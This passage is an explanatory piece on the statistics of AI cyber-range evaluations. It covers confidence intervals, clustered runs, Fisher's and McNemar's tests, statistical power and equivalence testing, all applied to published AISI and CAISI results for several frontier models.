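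Despite these changes, each OpenAI model from GPT-5.4 onwards shares at least one test with its successor. GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on both The Last Ones and CyScenarioBench. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on CyScenarioBench. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyScenarioBench, FrontierCyber and Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra then solved Zero Energy faster and more cheaply. Each newer model did better on the shared tests, but the gains can't be added together because they are in different units, such as extra scenarios on one test and extra finished runs on another.

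The series for Anthropic's models is shorter, running from Claude Opus 4.6 to the two Mythos Preview checkpoints. All were tested on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was also tested on Cooling Tower. AISI included the later Mythos 5 in its July comparison of a new range with an existing one, but scores from those runs are unreliable because of the faulty prompts and the material that agents left for one another. GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones is the main basis for comparing the two companies' models on AISI's ranges, but it predates both Astra models.

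## How much uncertainty a range result carries

A model's true completion rate on a range is the share of runs it would finish if evaluators could repeat the test indefinitely. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of that rate. A model that finishes three of its first ten runs might have a true rate anywhere from one in nine to three in five. Whether GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones twice or three times therefore matters less than the uncertainty that remains with either count.

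### What a 95% confidence interval means

Suppose a hundred laboratories each gave the same model ten runs on the same range, and each used its count of completed runs to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate. The intervals would differ, but about 95 of them should contain the true rate. The 95% describes how often the method works, and no laboratory can tell whether its interval is one of the five or so that don't contain the true rate.

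Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that an interval with a 95% chance of containing the true rate is a Bayesian credible interval, not a confidence interval, and requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, three successes in ten give a credible interval of 11% to 61%. This is almost the same as the best confidence interval for this count, so confusing the two does little harm here.

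A confidence interval is also not a prediction of the next ten runs, which have chance variation of their own. It accounts only for chance. If a misconfigured router gives every agent an easier start, a thousand runs will produce a very narrow interval around the completion rate for the misconfigured network, not the intended one.

### Intervals for ten or twelve runs

The textbook formula for a 95% interval around a success rate is:

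p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs. The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the observed rate typically varies from one set of n runs to another. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal curve.

The formula is unreliable with so few runs. For one success in ten, it gives an interval from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative rates. For twelve successes in twelve, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if GPT-6.2 Astra could never fail on Zero Energy. This happens because the formula uses the observed rate to calculate its own uncertainty, which comes out as zero whenever a model succeeds on every run or fails on every run.

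Bowyer and colleagues checked the formula on simulated tests with known success rates. They drew 100 rates at random and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100. Even with 100 results, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they contained it less often with smaller sets.

The Wilson interval avoids the problem by considering each possible true rate in turn. It keeps every rate for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that possible rate instead of the observed one. Solving for the two limits gives:

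(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With three successes in ten, the formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or 11% to 60%. With six in ten, it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or 31% to 83%.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the probabilities of the possible counts instead of a normal curve. It is easy to calculate when every run has the same outcome. If the true rate is r, the probability of twelve successes in a row is r¹². The lower limit is the rate at which that probability falls to 2.5%, which is 74%. By the same reasoning, the upper limit after ten failures in a row is 31%.

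| Result | Textbook formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 74% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |

The exact method guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true rate, but this makes the intervals wider. If a model's true rate is 30% and it makes ten runs, the textbook interval contains 30% in 84% of cases, the Wilson interval in 92% and the exact interval in 99%. Averaged over many possible rates, the Wilson figure is close to 95%, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval. The exact interval is still a reasonable choice when every run succeeds or every run fails, since an evaluator may prefer to be cautious in those cases.

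By these limits, GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%. The number of attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol is unpublished. If it failed all of 12 attempts, its true rate would be below about 26%, but if it failed all of 3, the rate could be as high as 71%.

Adding runs narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Thirty successes in a hundred runs would give a Wilson interval of 22% to 40%. A long run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, and at that price a hundred runs would cost about $8,500 per model.

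### Three bands that look alike

A shaded band or a vertical bar on a chart may show a confidence interval, a standard error, or the distance between the worst run and the best. These three measures can differ greatly for the same data. Model B, the invented model from the scoring example, finished all 32 steps in three runs and stopped at step 8 in the other seven, for an average of 15.2 steps. The last column below assumes that another ten runs gave the same results.

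| Band | After 10 runs | After 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One standard error either side of the average | 11.5 to 18.9 steps | 12.7 to 17.7 steps |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 7 to 23 steps | 10 to 20 steps |
| Minimum to maximum | 8 to 32 steps | 8 to 32 steps |

The confidence intervals in the table are approximate because the runs fall into two clumps. They extend a little more than 1.96 standard errors on either side because ten or twenty runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

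A standard error looks the most precise of the three because its band is about half as wide as a 95% interval. With plenty of data, the band from one standard error below the average to one above it contains the true value only about 68% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error in brackets under each score, and readers can multiply it by 1.96 to get half the width of a 95% interval. This works if the report labels the number, since "±8" alone could mean either a standard error or half the width of a 95% interval.

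The minimum-to-maximum band shows the spread of individual runs and doesn't measure how well the evaluator knows the average. More runs can widen the band but never narrow it, while a confidence interval for the average tends to narrow. Future runs also fall outside the band more often than readers may expect. If runs are independent and never tie, the next run has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the band from ten earlier runs, and a 1 in 3 chance if there were only five.

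AISI shades this minimum-to-maximum band on its step charts for The Last Ones. The bands of several older models can narrow after 10 million tokens because fewer runs remain, even if the models became no more consistent.

The shaded bands on two charts in AISI's May report mean different things. On the step chart, they run from each model's minimum to its maximum, so overlapping bands mean that some runs of one model went as far as some runs of another. On the chart of time horizons, they show uncertainty about each model's time horizon, estimated with a bootstrap. This method treats the collected results as a stand-in for all possible results and repeatedly draws new samples from them. AISI drew 1,000 samples, choosing tasks first and then runs within each task, and shaded the central 50% and 95% of the resulting estimates.

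Any of these bands can shrink to zero width when all the runs stop at the same step. Model A stopped at step 20 every time, so its minimum and maximum are equal, its standard error is zero, and a bootstrap would draw only runs that stopped there. But ten such runs are still compatible with a chance of up to 31% that the next run gets further.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Scores on single tasks can look much more certain than range scores because they summarise more runs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, on AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

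The smallest number of runs that can produce all four percentages is 105. In its April chart of expert tasks, AISI averaged five runs per task for every model, so 105 runs would mean 21 tasks. The four scores would then correspond to 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes. AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% in April, so the task set or the runs may have changed during the spring.

Five runs of one task provide less information than single runs of five different tasks. A model that has solved a task four times will probably solve it again, so the fifth run adds little. Statisticians call such groups of related results clusters. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when allowing for the shared passages.

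The design effect measures the loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the within-task correlation, roughly the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If ρ is 0, knowing the task doesn't help predict the result, and if it is 1, every task is either always solved or never solved. With five runs per task and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, so the 105 runs carry as much information as 25 independent runs (105 ÷ 4.2).

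A correlation that high is plausible. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of its longest tasks on every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. Tasks that a model never solves would raise the correlation further.

Whether the lost information matters depends on what the score is supposed to show. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work by the US standards agency that houses CAISI, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. With a correlation of 0.8, GPT-5.5's score would have these uncertainties:

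| What the score should describe | Standard error | 95% interval, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| These 21 tasks only | 2.0 points | 71.4% ± 3.9 |
| 105 runs treated as independent | 4.4 points | 71.4% ± 8.6 |
| All tasks of this kind | 9.0 points | 71.4% ± 17.7 |

The calculation that ignores clusters overstates the uncertainty about these 21 tasks, because a model that behaves consistently on each task would get a similar score if it attempted them again. It also understates the uncertainty about expert tasks in general, because a different set of 21 might have been noticeably easier or harder.

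### What the plus-or-minus figures probably mean

The four expert scores are also quoted with margins of ±8.0, ±8.7, ±9.8 and ±10.0 points. GPT-5.5's ±8.0 is close to two numbers in the table above, the half-width of a 95% interval that ignores clusters (8.6) and the standard error that allows for them (9.0). If ±8.0 is the half-width, the score is about twice as precise as it would be if ±8.0 were the standard error.

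| Model | Score | Reported margin | 95% half-width if runs were independent | 95% interval if the margin is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | ±8.0 | 8.6 | 56% to 87% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | ±8.7 | 8.9 | 52% to 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | ±9.8 | 9.6 | 33% to 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | ±10.0 | 9.6 | 29% to 68% |

None of the reported margins matches the half-width for independent runs. They are more likely to be standard errors based on the 21 task averages than 95% intervals that AISI calculated from those averages. Standard errors would imply within-task correlations between about 0.57 and 0.80, which is what one would expect when models solve some tasks every time. If the margins were 95% intervals, the correlation would have to be almost exactly zero for all four models, which is hard to believe.

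The margins are therefore probably standard errors, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, and a definition from AISI would override it. Miller also notes that Inspect, AISI's own evaluation software, has a built-in function for calculating standard errors. If the margins are standard errors, the four scores are much less certain than they would be if ±8 were a 95% margin.

Even these wider intervals are approximate, because they assume that averages follow the normal curve. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, Miller's recommended adjustment for clusters gave intervals that were too narrow on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters did well at every size they tested. AISI's expert set has only 21 tasks, which is small enough for this to be a concern.

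### One range and other ranges

All runs on a range belong to a single cluster. McFadyen and colleagues correctly treat The Last Ones as one task with several independent runs. The interval of 11% to 60% for three successes in ten applies only to how often the model would finish The Last Ones, not to how often it would finish a different range that the same designers might have built.

More runs reduce the first kind of uncertainty but not the second. The standard error for a model's average completion rate over all ranges of a given kind is:

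√(variance between ranges ÷ R + average variance between runs ÷ (R × m))

R is the number of ranges and m is the number of runs on each. Only the second term contains m, so adding runs doesn't reduce the first. Suppose, as Miller does for the questions in a benchmark, that the model's true rate on a randomly chosen range is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The two variances are then 1/12 and 1/6.

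| Ranges | Runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 32 points |
| 1 | 40 | 30 points |
| 1 | No limit | 29 points |
| 4 | 10 | 16 points |
| 10 | 4 | 11 points |

In this example, going from ten runs to forty on one range hardly reduces the standard error, while spreading those forty runs over ten ranges cuts it by nearly two thirds, though an extra range costs far more than an extra run. The real variance between AISI's ranges could be smaller, but the pattern would be the same.

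*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found the same pattern in existing benchmarks. One experiment used school mathematics problems generated from templates, where problems from the same template differed only in their details. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

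Resampling can't fix this when there are very few sources. In Qiu's software experiment, a test used 40 tasks from one code repository, and a bootstrap that resampled whole repositories never produced an interval containing the target score, because there were no other repositories to draw from. Resampling whole ranges has the same problem when an evaluator has only one range.

Qiu estimates the missing variance from earlier results. For the software tasks, the results of ten earlier systems predicted how much precision a typical new system would lose when its tasks came from only a few repositories. The prediction was within 3% when the tasks came from two or more repositories. An evaluator could try using Liu and colleagues' eight ranges or Irregular's ten scenarios in a similar way, to estimate roughly how much one model's success varies between networks. The estimate would be useful only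 if AISI's ranges vary about as much as those do. The method also worked poorly for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so it may not work for pass@k scores on ranges.

AISI had only two ranges in May and gave that as its reason for leaving them out of its time-horizon estimates. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished one of them twice as often as the other. Two ranges are enough to suggest that completion rates vary from range to range, but too few to estimate by how much.

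### What a hierarchical model can add

AISI has its own method for data with several layers. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a Bayesian model in which repeated attempts belong to tasks and tasks belong to broader domains. Applied to ranges, its simplest form would be:

finished runs on range j ~ Binomial(number of runs, pⱼ)

ln(pⱼ ÷ (1 − pⱼ)) ~ Normal(μ, σ)

In the first line, each range has its own completion rate, pⱼ, and chance determines how many runs finish. In the second, these rates, converted to log-odds, are scattered around a common average μ with a spread of σ. The model estimates the rates, μ and σ together. It pulls each range's rate towards the common average, most strongly for ranges with few runs. This adjustment, called partial pooling, keeps one lucky set of runs from dominating the result.

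In an example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. A plain average over all the answers is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. By contrast, the hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both.

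The method also suits agents that always solve some tasks and never solve others. AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the same work, reports this pattern on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. A model that allowed extra variation in success rates fitted the results better than one that gave every attempt the same chance of success. A 2026 conference paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared the method with a cluster bootstrap on an agentic benchmark. The method's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

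But a hierarchical model needs information about how much ranges differ, and with one or two ranges most of it has to come from the prior, the assumption made before seeing the data. In Luettgau and colleagues' example, the prior for σ favours values of around 0.1 or less, which corresponds to differences of about 2.5 percentage points between domains near 50%. The example had thousands of answers, which easily outweighed this prior. Twenty runs on two ranges probably would not be enough to do so, and the results would then imply that a score on The Last Ones applies almost equally well to other ranges, largely because the prior assumed small differences. An evaluator with so few ranges should repeat the calculation with several plausible values of σ and publish how much the interval changes.

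## Comparing two models whose confidence intervals overlap

If the 95% confidence intervals of two models do not overlap, that is good evidence that the models differ, but overlap is not evidence that they are the same. Readers of charts often assume it is, and *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for researchers in those fields, lists this among common misreadings of confidence intervals.

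Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap rule, which finds a difference only when two intervals don't overlap, with the standard test for a difference. The standard test finds every difference the rule finds, plus some where the intervals do overlap, so the rule misses real differences more often. Schenker and Gentleman advise against using the rule for formal testing unless the analyst knows its faults and lacks the information for a better test.

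### Why the overlap rule fails

Suppose two models' scores each have a standard error of 5 points. Each 95% interval extends 9.8 points either side of the score, so the intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are more than 19.6 points apart. The correct calculation first finds the standard error of the difference:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

In this example, the standard error of the difference is √(25 + 25), or 7.1 points, and 1.96 times this is 13.9. Any difference above 13.9 points is therefore larger than chance would usually produce, but a reader using the overlap rule would dismiss any difference up to 19.6 points.

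The overlap rule in effect adds the two margins of error, which would be right if bad luck for one model always came with equally good luck for the other. But the errors are independent, so they are rarely both large in opposite directions, and they often partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were really equal. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05. *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a quick way to estimate p from a chart. If two 95% intervals just touch, p is about 0.01, and if they overlap by about half the length of one arm (the distance from the score to the end of its interval), p is about 0.05.

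Another solution is to draw narrower intervals. In simulations for *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlapped came closest to matching a test at the 0.05 level. Both shortcuts work best when the two intervals are about equally wide.

### AISI's scores on expert tasks

On AISI's expert tasks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 68.6% ± 8.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% ± 9.8. If the margins are half-widths of 95% intervals, Mythos Preview's interval runs from 59.9% to 77.3% and GPT-5.4's from 42.6% to 62.2%, an overlap of 2.3 points. The difference between the scores is 16.2 points, with a margin of √(8.7² + 9.8²), or 13.1. The interval for the difference runs from 3.1 to 29.3 points and excludes zero, so Mythos Preview did better despite the overlap.

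However, the margins are more likely to be standard errors. In that case, the margin for the difference is 1.96 × 13.1, or 25.7 points, and the interval includes zero.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval if ± is a half-width | 95% interval if ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 minus Mythos Preview | 2.8 points | −9.0 to 14.6 | −20.4 to 26.0 |
| Mythos Preview minus GPT-5.4 | 16.2 points | 3.1 to 29.3 | −9.5 to 41.9 |
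| GPT-5.5 minus Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.8 points | 10.0 to 35.6 | −2.3 to 47.9 |

If the margins are standard errors, even the largest gap among the four models could be due to chance. But these intervals are for all tasks of this kind, and they don't account for the models having attempted the same tasks. For AISI's 21 or so expert tasks alone, the same margins imply a difference of about 16 ± 7 points between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4. It is fair to say that Mythos Preview did better on this set, but uncertain whether it would do better on a new one.

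GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is too small to show which model is better on any of these readings. The Decoder correctly reported that the gap was within the margin of error, but the data also don't establish its headline claim that GPT-5.5 "matches" Mythos Preview. Even on the narrower reading, GPT-5.5 could be anywhere from 9 points worse to nearly 15 points better.

### Fisher's exact test on range counts

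In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. With only ten runs per model, Fisher's exact test is safer to use, as it works directly with the counts.

The test assumes that the two models have the same true completion rate. Nine of the 20 runs finished, and under this assumption every set of nine runs was equally likely to be the set that finished. There are 167,960 such sets, and the next step is to count how many produce each split of the nine completions between the two models.

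| Finished runs for the two models | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 9, either way round | 20 | 0.01% |
| 1 and 8 | 900 | 0.5% |
| 2 and 7 | 10,800 | 6.4% |
| 3 and 6 | 50,400 | 30.0% |
| 4 and 5 | 105,840 | 63.0% |

The p-value is the total probability of the observed split and every less likely one. The first four rows add up to 62,120 ways, so p = 0.37. Two equally capable models would produce a split at least this uneven in more than a third of such tests. The calculation assumes that the models are equally capable, so 37% is not the probability that they are.

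The first completions of The Last Ones are also less conclusive than they look. In April, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint finished 3 of 10 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 finished 0 of 10. If both models were equally likely to finish, all three completions would still belong to the same model in 240 of the 1,140 ways to choose three runs out of 20, so p = 0.21. The completions prove that Mythos Preview can finish the range, but Opus 4.6 might also finish occasionally.

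GPT-5.4 also finished none of its ten runs. Combining the two older models into one group, with no successes in 20 runs, lowers p to 0.03. This is some evidence that Mythos Preview finishes more often than the older models taken together, but it is weaker than a p-value of 0.03 would normally be if the analyst decided to combine them only after seeing the results.

The difference is much clearer on Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol finished none of an unpublished number. If GPT-5.6 Sol had only three attempts, there are 455 ways to place three failures among the 15 runs, and only one gives all three to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the p-value is 1 ÷ 455, or about 0.002. With only two attempts, it would still be about 0.01.

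With ten runs each, a new model has to do much better than an old one before Fisher's test finds a significant difference. The new model has to finish at least five runs if the old one finished none, and at least nine if the old one finished three.

### How cautious the test is

Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is too conservative on small samples. It guarantees that the false alarm rate stays below a chosen limit, but the actual rate is well below that limit, so the test misses more real differences. They recommend a Bayesian comparison instead, which can also estimate the probability that one model is better.

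If every completion rate was equally likely before the test, scores of 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 give about a 90% probability that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint has the higher true rate. For 3 of 10 against 0 of 10, the probability that the higher-scoring model has the higher true rate is about 95%. These probabilities look stronger than the corresponding p-values of 0.37 and 0.21, but both fall short of the roughly 97.5% that corresponds to significance at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test. A reader could reasonably guess that the higher-scoring model is better in both cases, though neither order is established.

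An interval for the difference is more informative than either number. Bowyer and colleagues mention the hybrid score interval, which is built from the arms of the two Wilson intervals, the distances from each observed rate to its limits. The Wilson interval for 6 of 10 extends 29 points below the observed rate, and the one for 3 of 10 extends 30 points above it. The observed difference is 30 points, so its lower limit is 30 − √(29² + 30²), or −12 points. Adding the square root for the other two arms instead gives an upper limit of 60. The newer checkpoint could be slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on this range or much better.

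### Using steps as well as completions

Step counts can separate models that completion counts barely distinguish. In CAISI's tests on The Last Ones, the open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 finished one run in ten. If GLM-5.2 finished none of ten, Fisher's test on the completion counts would give p = 1, even though the six-step gap in their averages might well be real.

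A gap in average steps between two models may be due to chance if their runs vary a lot. In AISI's April results, the first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged six steps more than Opus 4.6. Three of the checkpoint's runs finished and the others averaged about 18 steps, so its standard deviation (a measure of spread) was at least 6.9 steps. Even at that minimum, the six-step gap would be statistically significant only if Opus 4.6's standard deviation was below about 5.8. We therefore can't tell from the published averages whether the gap is real, but we probably could from the step count of each run.

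With those counts, an evaluator could use a permutation test. A computer pools the 20 step counts, splits them at random into two groups of ten and records the difference between the group averages. It repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of splits that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. The test doesn't require the counts to follow a normal curve, which helps when some runs finish and the rest stop early. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that includes this test.

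In the scoring example, neither Model A's lead in average steps nor Model B's lead in finished runs is statistically significant, but an evaluator who tries both measures could present either model as the better one by reporting only the measure that favours it. Evaluators should choose the main measure before the first run.

### Pairing models on the same tasks

Some tasks are hard for every model. If two models attempt the same tasks, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and comparing them task by task removes much of this shared variation. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as:

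√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. If r is 0.5 and the standard errors are equal, pairing halves the variance (the square of the standard error). Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but that appears to be a slip, since the formula gives a half.

Pairing the scores by task could show whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 differ significantly on the expert tasks. The result depends on r, the correlation between the two models' scores across tasks. If the published margins are standard errors and r is 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 13.1 to 9.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 34. If r is 0.7, the interval runs from 2 to 30. It excludes zero once r exceeds about 0.61, or slightly more after a correction for the small number of tasks.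 AISI could settle the question by publishing each model's score on each task.

When each model has one result per task, the tasks that both solved or both failed don't help show which model is better. McNemar's test uses only the tasks that exactly one model solved, and calculates how often a fair coin would divide them at least as unevenly. On FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is weakest if the models solved no challenges in common, which gives a split of 86 to 34. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven only a few times in a million. GPT-6 Astra's advantage is therefore clear even without the results for each challenge, though the evidence may be somewhat weaker because challenges on the same product may be related.

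Pairing doesn't help with a single range, because nothing links one model's first run to the other's, but it becomes useful with several ranges. If a new model beat an old one on nine of ten scenarios, the coin calculation would give p = 0.02. With eight wins, p would be 0.11.

### Modelling tasks and runs together

A paired comparison of task averages gives a task with two runs the same weight as a task with twenty. A hierarchical model corrects for this, and for two models it could have this form:

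log-odds of success for the old model on task j = aⱼ

log-odds of success for the new model on task j = aⱼ + d + eⱼ

Here aⱼ is how well the old model does on task j, d is the new model's average advantage, and eⱼ lets that advantage vary by task. The result of interest is the interval for d. Leaving out eⱼ usually makes this interval too narrow, because it assumes the new model's advantage is the same on every task.

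Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons and found that every non-Bayesian method they tried gave intervals that were much too narrow on small datasets. Their paired Bayesian model did better, and they also consider the simpler unpaired version reasonable. With only one or two ranges, though, the prior would largely determine the result, as it does when evaluating a single AI model.

Evaluators can check the whole procedure by applying it to two sets of runs from the same model, where any difference must come from chance or a fault in the method. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. It also cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A procedure with that fault would often find a difference in a null test.

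### How many runs a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. If two models' true completion rates are 30% and 60%, Fisher's test on ten runs each will give a significant result only about 12% of the time, so a non-significant result is almost no evidence that the models are equal.

The usual target is 80% power. The number of runs each model needs is approximately:

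n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For true rates of 30% and 60%, the formula gives (1.379 + 0.563)² ÷ 0.09, or 42 runs per model. Fisher's test is more conservative and would require about 49.

| True completion rates | Runs per model | Cost for both models at $85 a run |
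|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 | $7,140 |
| 30% and 50% | 93 | $15,810 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 | $60,520 |

Halving the difference between the models roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it, and so the cost. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the 84 runs in the first row would cost about $36,000. That is still modest next to five months of work on the range, so saving money by doing only ten runs per model seems unwise when the purpose is to rank two models. Ten runs are enough to show that a model can finish a range at all, if it does so fairly often.

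For single tasks, the smallest difference a test can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. With the paired standard error of 9.3 points from the example above, the smallest detectable difference is 26 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the four models on AISI's expert tasks. More runs of the same tasks would reduce it only a little.

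### Showing that two models are equivalent

To show that two models are about equally good, an evaluator first sets an equivalence margin, the smallest difference that would matter. The evaluator then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the models and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. A 90% interval is enough because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

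If AISI considered differences of less than 10 points on expert tasks unimportant, an equivalence test would require the 90% interval for GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview to lie between −10 and 10 points. The interval runs from −7 to 13 points if the published margins are 95% half-widths, and from −17 to 22 if they are standard errors, so the test would not show equivalence in either case.

Identical scores don't show that two models have similar true success rates. If each model finishes 3 of 10 runs, the 90% confidence interval for the difference between their rates extends about 31 percentage points either side of zero. If both true rates were 30%, it would take about 90 runs per model to show that the rates are within 20 points of each other, and about 360 to show that they are within 10.

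Perfect scores give narrower intervals. The two Astra models completed Zero Energy in 11 of 11 and 12 of 12 runs. The 90% interval for the difference in their completion rates runs from −18 to just under 20 percentage points, so the rates would count as equivalent within a margin of 20 points. The models could still differ in speed or cost.

Analysts have to set the equivalence margin before they see the confidence interval. An analyst who chooses it afterwards, for example by setting it at 20 after seeing an interval of −18 to 20, can declare almost any two models equivalent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* sets the margins for its own comparisons in advance.

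### One striking comparison among many

Four models form six pairs, and nine form 36. If six independent comparisons each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26%. A report that prints only the most striking pair doesn't show how many pairs it was chosen from.

Holm's correction deals with this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one less, and so on. It then raises any corrected value that is lower than the one before it to match. If AISI's margins are 95% half-widths, the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 has a p-value of 0.015, the fourth smallest of the six. Holm's correction multiplies it by three, which gives 0.046, barely significant at the 0.05 level.

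Correcting for multiple comparisons can leave some rankings unsupported, even on very large benchmarks. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. The analysis used only overall scores, so comparing the models question by question might have shown more of the gaps to be significant.

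An analyst can compare two models on a range at any of nine milestones, at any token budget, and by completions, steps or cost. Each extra comparison is another chance for a false alarm, and so is each new look at the data when evaluators add runs until p drops below 0.05. Evaluators can avoid most of this problem by writing a short plan beforehand, with one main comparison and a fixed number of runs. They can still report surprising differences they find later, as long as they label them as exploratory and test them on new runs.

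### Wording the conclusion

A report should give the counts, the difference and its confidence interval, and the number of comparisons the evaluator made. The conclusion can then take one of three forms.

| Conclusion | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference shown | The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, after any correction for multiple comparisons | "On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 finished 0 of 10, a difference of 60 points (95% interval 20 to 83)." |
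| Equivalence shown within a margin | The 90% interval lies inside a margin chosen beforehand | "On Zero Energy, the completion rates of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by less than our margin of 20 points (90% interval −18 to 20)." |
| Undecided | Neither condition holds | "On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The difference of 30 points (95% interval −12 to 60) does not settle which model finishes more often." |

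The second example assumes that AISI chose the margin before the test. Enough data can also show that a difference is real but smaller than the margin, and evaluators should then report that one model is better by an amount too small to matter. Phrases such as "on par" and "no difference" are accurate only for results that have passed an equivalence test. For most comparisons based on ten runs, "undecided" is accurate.

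## Testing whether range gains exceed single-task gains

A new model might be better than an older one at long attacks without being better at individual security problems. Evaluators can test for this by giving both models the same ranges and single tasks under the same conditions, then checking whether the newer model scores higher on the ranges but about the same on the single tasks.

A larger gain on ranges than on single tasks is evidence of greater autonomy only if the single-task benchmark had room for a higher score and the difference between the gains is larger than chance would explain. None of the five comparisons below clearly meets both conditions, though one comes close.

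There is good reason to expect range gains and single-task gains to diverge. Irregular calls each step of an attack an atomic task, a focused problem in one area of security, and argues that solving these tasks is a different capability from sustaining a whole intrusion. If so, two models could be equally good at every step and still differ at completing the whole attack. But range gains can also exceed single-task gains without any difference in planning, because small differences at each step add up.

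### How small differences compound

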